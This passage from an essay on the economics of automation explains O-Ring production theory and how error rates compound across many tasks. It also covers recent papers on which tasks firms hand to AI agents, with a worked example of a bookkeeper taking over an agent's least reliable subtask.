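Economists have studied jobs with many essential parts since long before AI agents. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In its simplest form, the theory is the product rule with a price attached:

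expected output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the value of a perfect product, and each q is the quality of one task, measured as the expected share of that value left after the task. An error can therefore reduce a product's value without destroying it.

Improving one task is worth more when the others are done well. If 19 tasks have a quality of 90% each, raising the twentieth from 90% to 99% adds 1.2% of B. If the other 19 have a quality of 99%, the same improvement adds 7.4% (own arithmetic). Kremer concluded that firms will put highly skilled workers together and that wages will rise steeply with skill. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), applied this reasoning to automation and concluded that when machines make some steps more reliable or cheaper, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

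Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers have limited time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. As an invented example (not from the paper), suppose a worker spends an hour on each of two tasks and does both at 90% quality, so the product keeps 81% of its value. A machine can do the first task at only 85%. If the machine takes over that task and the worker uses the freed hour to raise the second task to 97%, the product keeps 82%, so the firm gains even though the machine does the first task worse than the worker did.

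Firms therefore cannot decide which tasks to automate by comparing people and machines one task at a time. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, they may also have to automate several tasks at once to profit, so automation can happen in jumps even if machines improve smoothly. Wages can rise when only some tasks are automated, because the tasks left to people limit the value of everything else. Gans and Goldfarb infer that forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI could do will overstate job losses.

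How reliable a system must be depends on the job. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas thinks that most real production needs every task done properly, and gives the example of a drummer who is on the beat only most of the time. But an employee who answers 100 unrelated emails can get one wrong without affecting the other 99. For such work, an agent's average success rate is a good measure of its value.

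### Leaving the hard subtasks to people

If one subtask causes most of the failures, a person can do that one and leave the rest to the agent. Suppose the accounts agent gets 19 subtasks right 99.5% of the time each and the contract decision right 62% of the time. It closes the accounts correctly in 56% of months, which is below the 62.5% needed to break even with an hour's review. If a bookkeeper who is right 95% of the time takes over the contract decision, spending ten minutes on it, the rate rises to 86%. With the costs in the first table, the office goes from losing about $25 a month to gaining about $87 (own arithmetic). The 86% rate is still below the 91% needed to skip the review.

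The arrangement works best if the hard subtasks are few and close together, because each handoff between a person and an agent takes preparation and often checking. The contract decision is the eleventh of the 20 subtasks, so the agent can still do ten in a row before it and nine after. If five hard subtasks were spread evenly through the job, the agent could do only two or three in a row.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. In the paper's data, AI tends to carry out consecutive steps, and a step is more likely to go to AI if a neighbouring step does. Jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. The order of the steps therefore matters as well as how many of them AI can do.

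These patterns support the idea that firms don't automate each step separately. They don't establish that people keep the hardest steps, or that the finished work is more reliable when they do. Neighbouring steps may both go to AI simply because they are similar. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that productivity can rise without proportional job losses when AI takes a concentrated group of subtasks and workers focus on the rest. To test whether this division of work also improves reliability, researchers would have to compare error rates in the finished product when an agent does everything, when a person does everything, and when a person does only the subtasks the agent fails at most often.
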